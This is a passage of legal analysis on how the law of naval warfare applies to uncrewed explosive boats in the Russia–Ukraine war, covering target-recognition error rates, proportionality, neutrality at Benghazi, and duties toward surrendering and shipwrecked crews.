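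The defender of a port has the opposite problem and must pick out an attack boat among yachts and fishing boats. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, assembled 25,262 images for a shore camera system. Of the 71,501 vessels labelled in them, only 300 were uncrewed boats of the kind the system must find. Reifschneider also tested a check that compares a vessel's movements with the type the camera system reports. It wrongly flagged 4.9 percent of harmless traffic overall, but 12.3 percent of recreational craft. The test replayed recorded tracks on a computer, with transponder reports in place of radar, and included no trial at sea.

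The duty to distinguish also binds the defender. A gun crew that fired at every flagged vessel would shoot at about one in eight harmless pleasure boats, so being flagged can justify a closer look or a warning but hardly an attack. As the gap between 4.9 and 12.3 percent shows, the error rate for one group of civilians can be much higher than the average.

### An invented example

Suppose a boat's software finds 95 percent of lawful targets and wrongly flags 2 percent of other ships as targets. These numbers and the two places in the table are invented.

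| | Busy shipping area | Naval anchorage |
|---|---|---|
| Ships present | 200 | 10 |
| Lawful targets among them | 4 | 8 |
| Lawful targets flagged, on average | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| Other ships flagged, on average | 3.9 | 0.04 |
| Share of flags that are right | 49% | 99.5% |

The software is the same in both places, but the number of protected ships differs. At a 2 percent error rate, it would mistake an average of 3.9 of the 196 protected ships in the shipping area for targets. The anchorage has only two protected ships. A boat that struck the first ship it flagged would be about as likely to hit a civilian vessel as a lawful target in the shipping area, but would almost never hit a civilian vessel in the anchorage.

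For 99 percent of its flags in the shipping area to be right, the software could mistakenly flag only about 0.02 percent of other ships, a hundredth of the assumed rate. A second check can help if it makes different mistakes. If a second sensor had the same error rates but erred independently, and the boat attacked only when both flagged the same ship, they would together flag about 3.6 lawful targets and 0.08 other ships, so about 98 percent of the flags would be right. But two cameras pointed at the same hull through the same fog tend to make the same mistake, and an operator who sees only the software's picture may make it too.

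An attacker who knows that half the software's flags are wrong could hardly claim to have done everything feasible to attack only military objectives. Better software would help, but the commander can do more by restricting where and what the boat may attack. For example, a commander who confines the boat to a naval anchorage has excluded most protected ships before it leaves.

Limiting where an uncrewed boat may attack requires current information about which ships are in the area. During the 1973 Arab–Israeli War, as Kraska recounts from the Newport Manual, Israeli forces fighting Syrian missile boats sank two merchant ships at the Latakia anchorage. An anchorage that held only warships last week may hold a grain ship today. The boat also has to know its own position accurately to stay inside the permitted area.

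Limits on target type work well for warships, which are lawful targets by status and can often be recognized by their hulls, but badly for merchant ships. Some tankers are lawful targets, but a camera cannot show whose fuel a tanker carries or where the fuel is going. A commander could defensibly instruct software to attack one class of corvette within a closed naval area. An instruction to attack tankers would not settle whether each tanker the boat met was a lawful target, unless the commander had already identified a ship by name and the software only had to find it again.

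### Whether the people aboard count

An attack on a lawful target is still illegal if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage". The comparison depends on what the attacker could know beforehand, so the outcome alone doesn't show whether the attack was lawful. A badly planned attack may have been unlawful even if it hurt nobody.

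There is a dispute about which civilians count in a proportionality assessment at sea. In Kraska's view, the target is the ship, so the attacker counts civilians and civilian objects near it but nobody aboard. Kraska applies this view to a naval survey ship with a mostly civilian crew, and to the *Wilhelm Gustloff*, a German troop transport that was also evacuating civilians when a Soviet submarine sank it in January 1945. Nearly 10,000 people were aboard, including at least 4,000 children, and most of them died. Kraska considers the ship a lawful target because it carried anti-aircraft guns and about 1,000 naval personnel.

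McLaughlin likewise holds that the civilian crews of auxiliaries share their ship's liability to attack and are not collateral damage. He acknowledges another approach, under which proportionality applies to these crews but the value of sinking an auxiliary will usually outweigh the harm. Both approaches will normally allow attacks on warships and most auxiliaries. They can produce different results when a merchant ship has become a target because of its cargo, or when a warship is full of passengers.

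The landing ships at Kerch are an example of warships carrying passengers. On Kraska's view, Ukraine could have attacked one mid-crossing without weighing the lives of the civilians on its deck. On the other view, Ukraine had to weigh those lives and consider waiting until the civilians had gone ashore. The duty to consider waiting might matter more in practice, since the passengers leave a ferry at the end of every trip.

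The text of the San Remo Manual supports counting the people aboard a target. It defines collateral casualties as loss of life or injury among "civilians or other protected persons", with no exception for those on the target. Kraska argues from the drafting history that the drafters meant the proportionality rule only for passenger liners and vessels. Of 21 expert comments on the targeting rules, only one raised collateral damage, and it concerned those ships. This argument is unconvincing because paragraph 46 applies to "attacks" in general. Paragraph 52 also already contains a separate proportionality test for passenger vessels that have lost their exemption, so on Kraska's reading the general rule would add almost nothing.

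Both sides cite the *Lusitania*, a British liner that a German submarine sank in 1915, killing 1,198 people. Kraska lists Germany's reasons for the attack, including 5,400 cases of ammunition aboard, and uses the case to argue that passengers on a lawful target do not count in the proportionality assessment. The drafters' commentary to the San Remo Manual uses the sinking as an example of disproportionate loss.

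States take different approaches to the people aboard a targeted ship. Under Norway's 2025 manual, their status is irrelevant to whether the ship may be attacked. The US *Commander's Handbook* generally does not require a separate assessment of the people on a lawful target unless the commander has "particular information", and it includes civilian workers aboard in that assessment. New Zealand requires its commanders to weigh civilian lives before attacking a civilian ship. The Newport Manual leaves open whether passengers on a merchant vessel count. Stephens and Zeith write in the *International Review of the Red Cross* that the Protocol's targeting rules fit uneasily with older naval law, especially for merchant ships and the civilians on them.

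The claim that naval war endangers few civilians also depends partly on leaving out the civilians aboard ships. In the Second World War, according to Smit and Thynne, civilian crew on American and British merchant ships were more likely to die than soldiers at the front. Counting these people would not make every merchant ship immune from attack. Attacking a tanker with fifteen crew that is bringing fuel to an army may still be proportionate. But the attacker would have to judge whether it is, and consider whether using another weapon or attacking at another time would spare the crew.

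### Harbours and the people who work in them

Dockers, crane drivers, hotel guests and the crews of neighbouring ships all count in the proportionality assessment, because the dispute is only about people aboard the target. Several of the attacks since 2022 took place in or near a harbour, where Additional Protocol I's rules on effects on land apply, so the more lenient standard for the open sea would not have governed them.

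A navy planning such an attack has to count the expected harm from any foreseeable second explosion as well as from the boat's own charge. A second explosion may be foreseeable if the ship carries ammunition or lies beside a fuel terminal. The navy should also consider the time of day, because a berth where two hundred people work at noon may be almost empty before dawn. If it loses nothing by waiting, it should attack when fewer people are there.

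If Ukraine was aiming at the commercial port when explosions hit the Sochi waterfront during a concert, the planners had to find out what they feasibly could about who would be nearby, and concerts are normally public knowledge. They also had to consider what a boat might do if Russian fire damaged it or pushed it off course. The blasts' distance from the port is therefore not a complete defence, because the assessment had to include any foreseeable risk that a boat would stray or that stopped boats would explode near the beach. These duties do not by themselves make the attack unlawful, since nobody has established what the target was or what the planners knew.

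### Oil in the water

Sinking a loaded tanker can harm people and wildlife far from the ship. The San Remo Manual includes damage to the natural environment in its definition of collateral damage, so the attacker must weigh an expected spill against the military advantage. Paragraph 44 separately requires due regard for the environment and bans wanton damage that military necessity does not justify. Heintschel von Heinegg doubts that this ban has become customary law, in his comparison for the Lieber Institute.

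Article 35(3) of Additional Protocol I absolutely bans methods of warfare that are intended or expected to cause "widespread, long-term and severe damage" to the natural environment. The damage must meet all three conditions, and the ICRC's commentary takes "long-term" to mean decades. The Newport Manual treats the ban as binding only on parties to the treaty, but Russia and Ukraine are both parties. The ban also applies on the open sea, because Article 35 is outside the part of the Protocol that is limited to effects on land.

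A single tanker is unlikely to reach that limit. Mark Jessup, a US Navy lawyer, considered the question in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2022) after a Russian missile attack on the *Millennial Spirit*. The tanker, adrift since it was shelled that February, carried about 600 tons of diesel, or somewhat over 4,000 barrels. Jessup compared this with the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi forces released more than 4 million barrels of oil into the Persian Gulf and set fire to over 700 wells. Many observers concluded that even this damage, though widespread and severe, did not last long enough to meet the treaty's test. A supertanker holds about 2 million barrels, so Jessup concluded that the absolute ban would not protect even a ship of that size if it was a lawful target.

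The comparison by volume is useful but incomplete, because oil can do more lasting harm in a sheltered bay or a river mouth than in open water, and the Black Sea is almost enclosed. Still, the absolute ban covers only damage that lasts for decades, which is a very high threshold. The ordinary proportionality test is more likely to affect a decision about a tanker, because it has no such threshold and a ruined fishing season or a polluted town beach can count. The United States rejects the absolute ban but accepts that environmental harm must be proportionate.

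An empty tanker such as the *Kairos* still carries fuel for its own engines, but attacking it risks much less pollution than attacking a full one. The duty to minimise harm therefore favours attacking tankers on their way to load. But an empty tanker on its way to collect an export cargo is harder to justify as a target than a full one. A commander cannot use the smaller risk of pollution to make up for a weak case that the ship is a target, because the ship must be a lawful target before proportionality is considered.

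After a spill, the attacker may find clean-up vessels working around the damaged ship. The San Remo Manual exempts them from attack if they were designed or adapted only for that job. The Newport Manual gives them no special exemption, but a civilian clean-up vessel is still a civilian object. A naval tug laying booms is normally a lawful target because it belongs to the armed forces, so it would need the San Remo exemption to be protected. Even that exemption may not cover the tug if it does other work the rest of the year.

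## Neutral ports and waters

The law of neutrality forbids attacks in neutral waters, even on ships that would be lawful targets elsewhere. It protects states that take no part in a war, and in return they must stay impartial and keep the fighting off their territory. Neutral waters are a neutral state's ports and other internal waters, its archipelagic waters if it has any, and its territorial sea, which can extend up to 12 nautical miles from the coast.

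Hague Convention XIII of 1907 bans hostile acts by belligerents in neutral waters, and the San Remo Manual, from the International Institute of Humanitarian Law, lists such acts. These include attacks on ships in neutral waters, and attacks on ships far outside them if the attacking force is in neutral waters at the time. Belligerents also may not lay mines in neutral waters, or search or capture ships there.

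The neutral state must keep watch over its waters and prevent such acts as far as its means allow. It may let a belligerent warship take on enough food, water and fuel to reach a port at home. It may also allow repairs that make the ship seaworthy, but not repairs that restore its fighting strength. The ship must leave within 24 hours unless damage or bad weather keeps it there, although the Hague Convention lets a neutral state set a different period in its own legislation. In most waters, a neutral state can refuse entry to belligerent warships if it treats both sides alike.

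### The sinking of the *Merkury*

Early on 22 November 2026, explosive boats rammed the *Merkury*, a Russian guided-missile corvette, at the naval base in Benghazi, in eastern Libya. Satellite images showed the ship capsized and mostly under water. *Ukraine confirms it sank Russian corvette in Libyan port* (Höller, 2026) reports that Ukraine's SBU said it had carried out the attack with the Defence Forces. President Zelensky said Ukraine had used seven boats and had also destroyed a Ka-27 helicopter aboard the corvette.

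Later that day, boats hit the Russian cargo ship *Angara* off the city. The SBU described it as a sanctioned ship that carried weapons to Syria and Libya under the *Merkury*'s escort. Habib Badawi cautions in *When Europe's Wars Reach Africa's Shores* (allAfrica, 2026) that the ship's military role still needs independent verification.

Two Libyan military officials said their forces had destroyed at least four boats and that two boats had struck the corvette, which roughly fits Zelensky's figure. Other local military sources reported more than 20 further boats, according to Gulf News' *UN condemns drone attacks off Libya, urges investigation* (2026). The first casualty reports also conflicted. Reuters counted ten injured, both Russians and Libyans, while Al Jazeera reported one death. By 25 November two Libyan naval officers had died of their wounds, as DeCamp (2026) reported in *Two Libyan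 Naval Officers Die From Wounds Sustained in Ukrainian Attack*.

Libya has two rival governments, and both condemned the attack. The eastern one, which depends on Khalifa Haftar's forces and is close to Moscow, announced a joint investigation with Russia and complained to the UN. Haftar's army promised to retaliate. The internationally recognised government in Tripoli denied approving the operation, and on 29 November it recalled its ambassador to Ukraine for consultations, according to Xinhua's *Russia seeks explanations from Albania, Libya over alleged role in Benghazi* (2026). Musa al-Koni, vice-president of the Presidential Council in Tripoli, called the attack "a declaration of war against the Libyan state", as Cook (2026) reported in *Libya rages at Ukraine over ship strike*. Italy, which has largely supported Ukraine, called the attack a mistake.

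The UN mission in Libya asked for an independent investigation and warned that the country must not become a battleground for foreign conflicts. On 2 December Russia summoned the Albanian and Libyan ambassadors to protest, according to Al-Monitor's *Russia says Ukraine used Albanian coast for attacks on Russian vessels* (2026). The next day Russia's UN ambassador raised the attack in the Security Council, during what Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) describes as an open debate on protecting civilian seafarers. The attack was an odd example for that debate because the *Merkury* is a warship.

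Al-Koni also said he would take the matter to the International Court of Justice. Libya's mission in The Hague began a legal study to prepare a case, according to the newspaper Mansheet's *هجوم ميناء بنغازي* (2026), but no filing had become public by early December. The Court can hear the case only if Ukraine consents or has already accepted its jurisdiction, for instance in a treaty that covers the dispute. The UN Charter does not itself give the Court jurisdiction, so Libya would need another basis for bringing a claim that Ukraine broke the Charter.

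### A breach of neutrality

Schmitt and McLaughlin argue in *Sinking a Warship in a Neutral Port* (2026) that the strongest conclusion about the attack is that it violated neutrality law. They would reach the same conclusion whether the corvette was tied up at the quay or had left the harbour, as long as it was still in Libya's internal waters or its territorial sea, which extends 12 miles from the coast. This breach is easier to establish than the graver charge that Ukraine used force against Libya, because it depends mainly on where the ship was.

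Stefan Talmon, a German professor of international law, reaches the same conclusion in *Even the “Good Guys” Do Not Always Get Everything Right* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). As an enemy warship, the *Merkury* was a lawful target however far it was from the main fighting. But Articles 1 and 2 of Hague Convention XIII, which binds both Ukraine and Russia, forbid hostilities in neutral territorial waters, even against enemy warships.

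The *Angara* was at anchor outside the port. If it was carrying weapons for the Russian armed forces, it was probably a lawful target too, but an anchorage off a port is normally well inside the territorial sea. Further out, the boundary off Benghazi is disputed. Libya has claimed the whole Gulf of Sidra as internal waters since 1973, but the United States and other states reject the claim.

The wrong is mainly against Libya. In 1864 a Union warship seized the Confederate raider *Florida* in the Brazilian port of Bahia, and the US Supreme Court later held that such a capture was valid between the two belligerents and that only the neutral state could demand redress. By that reasoning, Russia has no claim of its own for the loss of the *Merkury*, but Libya can ask for an apology and compensation for the damage to its port and the deaths of its officers.

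Harm to those two officers also counted in the proportionality assessment. They were in the military, but under Additional Protocol I, anyone who neither belongs to the forces of a party to the conflict nor fights in it is a civilian. Ukraine's planners therefore had to weigh expected harm to Libyan sailors at the base as they would harm to dockworkers.

### Ukraine's possible defences

Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, defended the attack as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. According to gCaptain's *Ukraine Insists Attack on Russian Ships in Libya was Self-Defense* (2026), he said that a state may exercise this right beyond the territory under attack, on the aggressor's territory or in international waters. This is correct, but it does not cover Benghazi harbour, which is neither Russian territory nor international waters. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson also denied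 that Ukraine was spreading the war, according to Meduza's *Ukraine invokes U.N. Charter in defense of its strike on Russian warship* (2026).

Article 51 of the UN Charter gives Ukraine a good response to objections from Russia, which attacked it, but a much weaker one to objections from Libya, which did not. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found that neutrality applies to every international armed conflict, subject to the Charter. Ukraine could use that qualification to argue that the Charter right of self-defence overrides neutrality. But the Charter also protects Libya against the use of force on its territory, so it does not clearly favour Ukraine.

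The argument would also be dangerous for Ukraine, because the rules of naval warfare are the same for both sides. Ukraine has kept minehunters in British ports during the war because Turkey has closed the Turkish Straits to the warships of both belligerents. If an enemy warship were open to attack in any harbour, Russia could claim the right to attack those minehunters in Portsmouth.

Ukraine might argue instead that neutrality law does not protect anyone in a war of aggression. Talmon acknowledges that some have questioned whether the law still applies in such a war, but notes that several states, especially Switzerland, have invoked it in this one. Most of the debate has concerned countries that arm Ukraine. For example, the Lieber Institute's *Self-Defence, the Principle of Due Diligence, and the Law of Neutrality* considers whether collective self-defence could justify their departure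 from neutrality. In those cases the complaint comes from Russia, which began the war. Even if neutral states may help a victim of aggression, that does not mean the victim may fight in the harbour of one that has not chosen to help.

Libya's conduct gives Ukraine a better argument. Refuelling a warship is lawful, as Talmon explains, but Article 5 of the Hague Convention forbids a neutral state to let its port become a base of naval operations. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, said the *Merkury* had been in Benghazi for several days under a cooperation agreement with Russia. The usual limit is 24 hours, and nobody has reported damage or a storm that would excuse a longer stay. The port would begin to look like a base if Russia regularly used it to escort weapons shipments.

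Paragraph 22 of the San Remo Manual sets strict conditions for using force when a neutral state fails to stop such a violation. Ukraine would have had to notify Libya and give it a reasonable time to act. After that, it could use force only if the violation seriously and immediately threatened its security and it had no feasible and timely alternative. There is no public sign that Ukraine notified anyone. The corvette was taking on fuel for the voyage home, so the threat was hardly immediate, and Ukraine could have waited until the ship was more than 12 miles from the coast. Ukraine might answer that its boats often miss ships under way, as they did in 2023. That makes waiting less attractive, but Ukraine would still have had to notify Libya before attacking.

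In March 1915 British cruisers found the German cruiser *Dresden* at anchor off a Chilean island. It had stayed for more than 24 hours, and Chile had no force there that could intern it (hold the ship and its crew until the end of the war). The British opened fire, and the Germans scuttled their ship. Britain pointed out to Chile that the *Dresden* had abused Chilean neutrality, but still apologized in full. Ukraine's case at Benghazi is no better than Britain's, and arguably worse, since Chile had at least told the *Dresden* to leave.

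The division of Libya does not give Ukraine a legal justification either. Talmon considers it immaterial that the recognised government does not control the waters off Benghazi. Libya is still one state, and the harbour belongs to it whoever runs the city. Lack of control reduces what the recognised government has to do, because a neutral state's duty depends on its means, but the harbour is still neutral water. Some governments claim a right to act, mostly against armed groups, on the territory of a state that is "unwilling or unable" to stop attacks from there. They too would have to explain why the attack could not wait. It may have been unclear which Libyan government Ukraine should notify, but Ukraine could have written to both.

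If Tripoli had consented, Ukraine might have had a defence against Libya's complaint about its sovereignty, but Russia could then have accused Libya of abandoning its neutrality. Tripoli denies any agreement and Ukraine has not publicly claimed one, so no facts support this defence.

### Outside the territorial sea

The attack on the tanker *Kairos* in November 2025 was legally almost the reverse of the one at Benghazi. The ship was 28 nautical miles off the Turkish coast, well outside Turkey's territorial sea, so Ukraine could lawfully fight there, but it was doubtful whether the tanker was a lawful target.

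A neutral state's exclusive economic zone lies beyond its territorial sea and can reach 200 nautical miles from the coast. The state controls fishing, oil, gas and other resources there. Under the San Remo Manual, belligerents may fight in the zone but must have "due regard" for the state's rights, especially its platforms and the safety zones around them, and for the marine environment. They must also notify the state if they lay mines there. Due regard requires them to take these interests into account, which restricts them far less than a ban would. But an attacker could hardly claim to have shown due regard if it sent an explosive boat past a working gas platform without considering what would happen if the boat went astray.

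| Ship | Where Ukraine attacked it | Lawful target? | Lawful place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Merkury* | Benghazi naval base | Yes, as a warship | No |
| *Angara* | At anchor off Benghazi | Probably, if it was carrying weapons for Russia's forces | No, if within 12 nautical miles |
| *Kairos* | 28 nautical miles off Turkey | Doubtful | Yes, with due regard for Turkey's rights |
| *Sparta II* | Gulf of Finland, in international waters by Reuters' account | Probably, if it was carrying weapons, as Ukraine says | Yes, with due regard for neighbouring states |

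Ukraine's drone strike on the Russian cargo ship *Sparta II*, the day before the Benghazi attack, shows how close international waters can be to neutral waters. Finland and Estonia have deliberately left a corridor of international waters down the middle of the Gulf of Finland, but in places it is only about six nautical miles wide. The burning ship drifted into Finnish territorial waters before the Russians towed it away. Finland's defence minister said Helsinki had made clear to Kyiv that attacks near civilian shipping routes carried safety and environmental risks. Ukraine did not attack anyone in Finnish waters, so it probably did not breach the ban on hostilities there. But anyone planning an attack in such a narrow gulf can foresee that a disabled ship may drift into neutral waters, and due regard requires them to consider that risk.

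### Launching from neutral waters or crossing them

Nobody has publicly established where the Benghazi boats came from. Russia's UN ambassador said that Ukraine launched them from the Albanian coast and that Ukrainian "mercenaries" in western Libya guided them at the end, according to *Rusia ante la ONU* (2026) by the Russian state outlet RT en Español. Albania denies that anyone used its territory, and Russia has published no evidence. The SBU spoke of a "mother ship in the region", according to Advance.hr's *Rusija pozvala albanskog i libijskog veleposlanika zbog napada kod Bengazija* (2026). The eastern Libyan authorities suspect a launch from western Libya.

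These accounts have different legal consequences. If a ship launched the boats on the high seas, the launch itself did not breach any country's neutrality, whatever the ship's legal status. If the boats left from Albania, Ukraine used neutral territory as a base, and Albania also broke its duty as a neutral if it knew and could have stopped them. Operators in western Libya would raise the same problem for the government in Tripoli. Unlike a crewed warship, which brings its whole fighting force to the place of the attack, an uncrewed boat may involve one neutral country where it is launched, a second where its operators are and a third where it explodes.

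A boat might also cross neutral waters just to reach its target. Warships and auxiliaries can pass through a neutral territorial sea if the coastal state allows it, but they may not use it as a sanctuary, for example by hiding from an enemy patrol along the coast before turning out to sea to attack. If explosive one-way boats are weapons, as the Newport Manual holds, Ukraine could not send one through a neutral territorial sea without permission, even to shorten its route.

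The rules are more permissive in international straits. Belligerent ships keep their right of transit there in wartime, and the neutral state may not suspend it, but the ships may not attack the enemy on the way. The right covers ships and aircraft, so an uncrewed boat has it only if it counts as a ship. The Turkish Straits are an exception. Turkey has kept belligerent warships out of them since February 2022 under the Montreux Convention, so a belligerent would not gain passage there by classifying its boats as warships.

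### Drifting in after loss of link

The San Remo Manual has no rule on a boat that drifts into neutral waters after its operator has lost control, as happened at Constanța in June 2026. The Manual lists hostile actions by belligerent forces, such as attacking, capturing or laying mines. A boat floating into a harbour with nobody directing it does not fit this list well. Romania would therefore have difficulty showing that Ukraine had fought in Romanian waters, though it can still object to the intrusion and claim compensation for any damage.

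Ukraine might argue that the drift was beyond its control. The general law of state responsibility excuses a state when an irresistible force or unforeseen event makes it impossible to comply, but not if the state created the situation or accepted the risk. A storm that carries off a moored boat might qualify, but Russian jamming would hardly qualify because it is foreseeable. The manual lets a damaged warship stay in neutral waters for longer than 24 hours, but that rule is designed for a ship whose crew can explain themselves to the port authorities and make repairs. It offers little guidance for a drifting uncrewed boat carrying explosives.

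The answer changes if the boat's software keeps working. Suppose a boat loses its link, crosses into Romanian waters, classifies a ship as Russian and rams it. This is an attack in neutral waters, even if the operator would have stopped it. Ukraine could hardly call it an accident, because a commander released a boat that could attack by itself and had no effective limit on where it could do so.

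A neutral state may tow such a boat away, disarm it or destroy it, and the Hague Convention forbids the belligerents to treat the exercise of neutral rights as an unfriendly act. If the boat is a warship that fails to leave, the neutral state may intern it. If it is a weapon, returning it during the war could amount to supplying war material, which the convention forbids neutral governments to do. This may not much concern Romania, which has supplied arms to Ukraine throughout the war. A stricter neutral would have to keep the boat or blow it up, as Turkish experts did with the one that fishermen brought in near Trabzon.

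## Surrender and survivors in the water

The law protects a warship's crew in two situations, even when the ship is a lawful target in a lawful place. An attacker may not strike a crew that has surrendered, and after each engagement the parties to the war must search for the shipwrecked and collect them. Both rules assume that someone on the attacking side is close enough to see a white flag or pull a sailor out of the water. An uncrewed boat has no one aboard to rescue survivors, and at best it carries a camera that might show a surrender.

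Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, including a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. Article 40 bans what older texts call denying quarter. DCAF's *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* quotes its rule that "it is prohibited to order that there shall be no survivors". The article also bans threatening the enemy with such an order or fighting on that basis. Paragraph 43 of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's San Remo Manual repeats the ban for war at sea.

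These protections do not depend on the attacking boat's status. According to *From technology to law*, a boat would gain the right to demand surrender if it had warship status. But a state that attacks with a weapon must respect a surrender even if it never demanded one.

### How a ship can surrender to a boat

The *Commander's Handbook* (US Marine Corps, 2022) lists several signs of surrender. A ship can haul down its flag, hoist a white one, stop its engines and answer the attacker's signals, or send its crew to the lifeboats. The attacker must then stop attacking. A ship that merely runs away has not surrendered. The offer must also come when the attacker can receive it and act on it, which the Handbook notes is difficult during a battle.

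An operator watching through a boat's camera would notice some of these signs more easily than others. At night, an infrared camera should show lifeboats full of people but may not show a white flag, because cloth soon takes on the temperature of the air. The operator would hear a radio call from the captain only if the boat had a suitable receiver and relayed the sound ashore. A low camera on a fast boat may have a clear view of the ship for less than two minutes, so the captain has to decide whether to surrender, and the operator has to respond, within that time.

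The crew would also have to stop firing, giving up its best defence without knowing whether anyone is watching. Few captains would do that when the first boat appears. Surrender is more likely after a hit or two, when the ship is disabled and more boats are coming. Ukraine's military intelligence claimed six hits on the corvette *Ivanovets*. In an attack like that, the operators of the later boats need to look at the ship again before they strike.

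An uncrewed boat can accept a surrender but cannot take prisoners. Some writers hold that nobody can surrender to a force that is unable to take control of them. The philosopher Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, rejects this as an excuse for attacking, but warns that if nobody takes the crew into custody, its members may rejoin the war after a reasonable time, and attackers who know this may come to distrust every offer of surrender.

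It is possible to surrender to a machine. In 1991, Iraqi soldiers on the Kuwaiti island of Faylaka waved white cloths at an American Pioneer drone that was spotting for a battleship's guns. The Americans had forces nearby to collect them, whereas Ukraine has few ships to send to the Russian coast. Ukrainian operators might order a surrendered ship by radio to steer for a Ukrainian port. If the ship turned for home instead, it would lose its protection from attack because it would be trying to escape.

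### Boats that cannot recognise surrender

The law does not require an attacker to invite surrender before attacking, and navies have long used weapons that cannot recognise it. Sparrow gives the example of the American Mk 48 torpedo, which may run for up to forty minutes at its maximum range. If the target ship surrenders during that time, destroying it is tragic but not a war crime, provided it gave no sign of surrender before the launch. On this view, a boat whose software cannot recognise surrender may attack a crewed ship, because the person who launches the boat has already checked for signs of surrender. Article 41 gives this view some support, since it protects people whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as out of the fight.

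The comparison with a torpedo weakens the longer the boat operates alone. Sparrow distinguishes weapons on a "tight leash", which soon strike one of a few targets that a person has just observed, from weapons on a "long leash", which may search a wide area for days. When a boat on a long leash finds a ship, nobody has checked whether that ship has surrendered. According to the ICRC (2026), autonomous weapons in general respond to generalised target profiles, so their users cannot determine in advance whom or what they will strike. A profile that matches a corvette would normally still match it after it raised a white flag.

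Critics can therefore argue that a commander who sends out such a boat is denying quarter, because the crew it attacks cannot surrender. Defenders can reply that the commander does not intend this and might well prefer a boat that could recognise surrender. Sparrow thinks the answer depends on whether the ban on denying quarter requires attackers to keep surrender possible or only forbids them from deliberately preventing it. The ban's words "order" and "threaten" suggest a deliberate policy, so a technical limitation alone probably does not breach it.

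Article 41 supports a better objection, because it covers what the attacker *should* recognise. A torpedo has no camera that could show a lifeboat, but if an uncrewed boat uses cameras to tell a corvette from a ferry, its owner would struggle to justify not training the software to recognise lifeboats too.

Sparrow considers naval surrender one of the easier kinds for machines to recognise, because ships signal it with flags and lights. Telling a real surrender from a fake one is harder. Ships could carry beacons that broadcast an agreed surrender signal, but the first explosion might destroy the beacon, so attackers would still have to respect the older signals. A navy could also send its autonomous boats only against uncrewed targets. No question of surrender arose in the two fights between Ukrainian and Russian boats in autumn 2026. However, a navy that accepted this limit could not use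 its autonomous boats against enemy warships.

If a boat cannot recognise surrender, using it against a warship that an operator identified minutes earlier seems defensible, but letting it roam for days among crewed ships is much harder to defend.

### Two duties to help people at sea

Article 98 of UNCLOS, a peacetime rule, requires states to make the masters of their ships help anyone in danger of being lost at sea, unless doing so would seriously endanger the ship, its crew or its passengers. Longworth and Dalman, in *Rescue at Sea in Armed Conflict*, hold that this duty continues in wartime and applies to warships too.

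The duty to assist is hard to apply to an uncrewed boat. Global ECCO cites it as an example of a rule that states wrote for crewed craft. If the boat is only a weapon, it has no master who could owe the duty. The exception for danger to the ship also makes little sense for a boat the navy intends to blow up. But Longworth and Dalman point out that "render assistance" is broader than "rescue", so a boat could assist by using its sensors to help other ships find survivors.

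Article 18 of the Second Geneva Convention of 1949 imposes a separate duty in wartime. After an engagement, the parties must promptly take "all possible measures" to find and pick up the shipwrecked, wounded and sick, protect them from ill-treatment, see that they receive care, and search for the dead. The duty covers enemy sailors as well as a party's own. It binds the parties to the conflict, so it applies whether the uncrewed boat counts as a warship or a weapon.

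Longworth and Dalman of the Swedish Defence Research Agency explain how this applies to armed boats. Article 18 applies first to commanders on the spot or nearby. If there is no commander at the scene, the party must find other ways to carry out the duty. This is a duty of means, so what a party must do depends on its capabilities and the situation, and a death in the water does not by itself prove a breach. The attacker may not have to collect survivors itself if other vessels close by can do so, but it must at least not hinder those vessels.

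The attacker must also plan for survivors before the attack. Longworth and Dalman connect this duty to the legal assessment of the target and the military advantage. That is a rather weak basis, because the likely deaths of enemy sailors do not make an attack on a warship disproportionate. The words "all possible measures" are a better basis, because what is possible after an attack depends on what the attacker has prepared. A navy that sends only uncrewed boats knows beforehand that they cannot pull anyone out of the water.

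It can be hard to tell when the duty begins, because Article 18 applies only after an engagement, while the equivalent rule for land warfare applies "at all times". *The Sea is Still Cruel* (Barker 2017) finds the end of a modern naval engagement difficult to identify, and the ICRC's commentary leaves the question to a "good faith assessment". If several boats attack in turn, the engagement is hardly over while the ship is still firing at the next one. It is probably over once the ship has sunk and the operators have turned the remaining boats away.

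A delay in rescue can be fatal. Barker, a Royal Navy lawyer, notes that the body cools about 25 times faster in water than in air. People may survive only fifteen minutes in freezing water, and sometimes only one to six hours in milder conditions. The *Ivanovets* sank at the end of January and the landing ship *Tsezar Kunikov* in mid-February, so any crew in the water could not have waited long for help.

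### The fighter crew of 2 May 2025

Longworth and Dalman apply these duties to a Ukrainian boat, probably a Magura V7, that shot down a Russian fighter near a naval base in the eastern Black Sea on 2 May 2025. A civilian ship rescued the two crew members from the sea. Accounts from that month conflict, but reports of a hit on another fighter early the next day suggest that they describe two different aircraft.

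The crew probably had no chance to surrender in the air. According to the Handbook, pilots generally do not offer to surrender in air combat, and attackers often pursue a damaged aircraft until it is destroyed because they cannot verify its condition. But an attacker may not fire on people parachuting from a disabled aircraft unless they fight on the way down. Once the two men were in the water, they were legally shipwrecked, because the Second Geneva Convention counts forced landings at sea from aircraft as shipwreck.

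Russia and Ukraine then both had a duty towards them. Russia was much better placed to act because it had a naval base nearby. Ukraine's boat could not carry them, but its operators probably knew roughly where the men had come down. Unless Ukraine knew that help was on its way, it should have passed on the location. It also had to leave the rescuing ship alone. Because the duty concerns effort, the men's survival does not show whether Ukraine did enough.

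A rescue helicopter would have been a harder case. Under paragraph 179 of the San Remo Manual, aircraft searching for the shipwrecked fly at their own risk unless they are protected medical aircraft or the two sides have agreed otherwise. Russia also uses helicopters to hunt uncrewed boats, so an operator might not know why one was approaching. The manual's wording might allow the operator to fire, but the duty not to hinder rescue weighs against it. If the operator could see the helicopter lifting the men from the water, firing would endanger the men, whom the law protects.

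### Submarines and missiles

The question of survivors arose with submarines long before uncrewed boats. In 1942, after Allied attacks on a German submarine that was trying to rescue people from the liner *Laconia*, Admiral Karl Dönitz ordered his crews to stop all such rescues. According to Just Security's *Sinking Iran's Frigate IRIS Dena and the Law of Naval Warfare*, the Nuremberg tribunal found that the order violated the 1936 protocol on putting merchant crews in safety, but did not count the breaches in Dönitz's sentence because British and American submarines had done the same.

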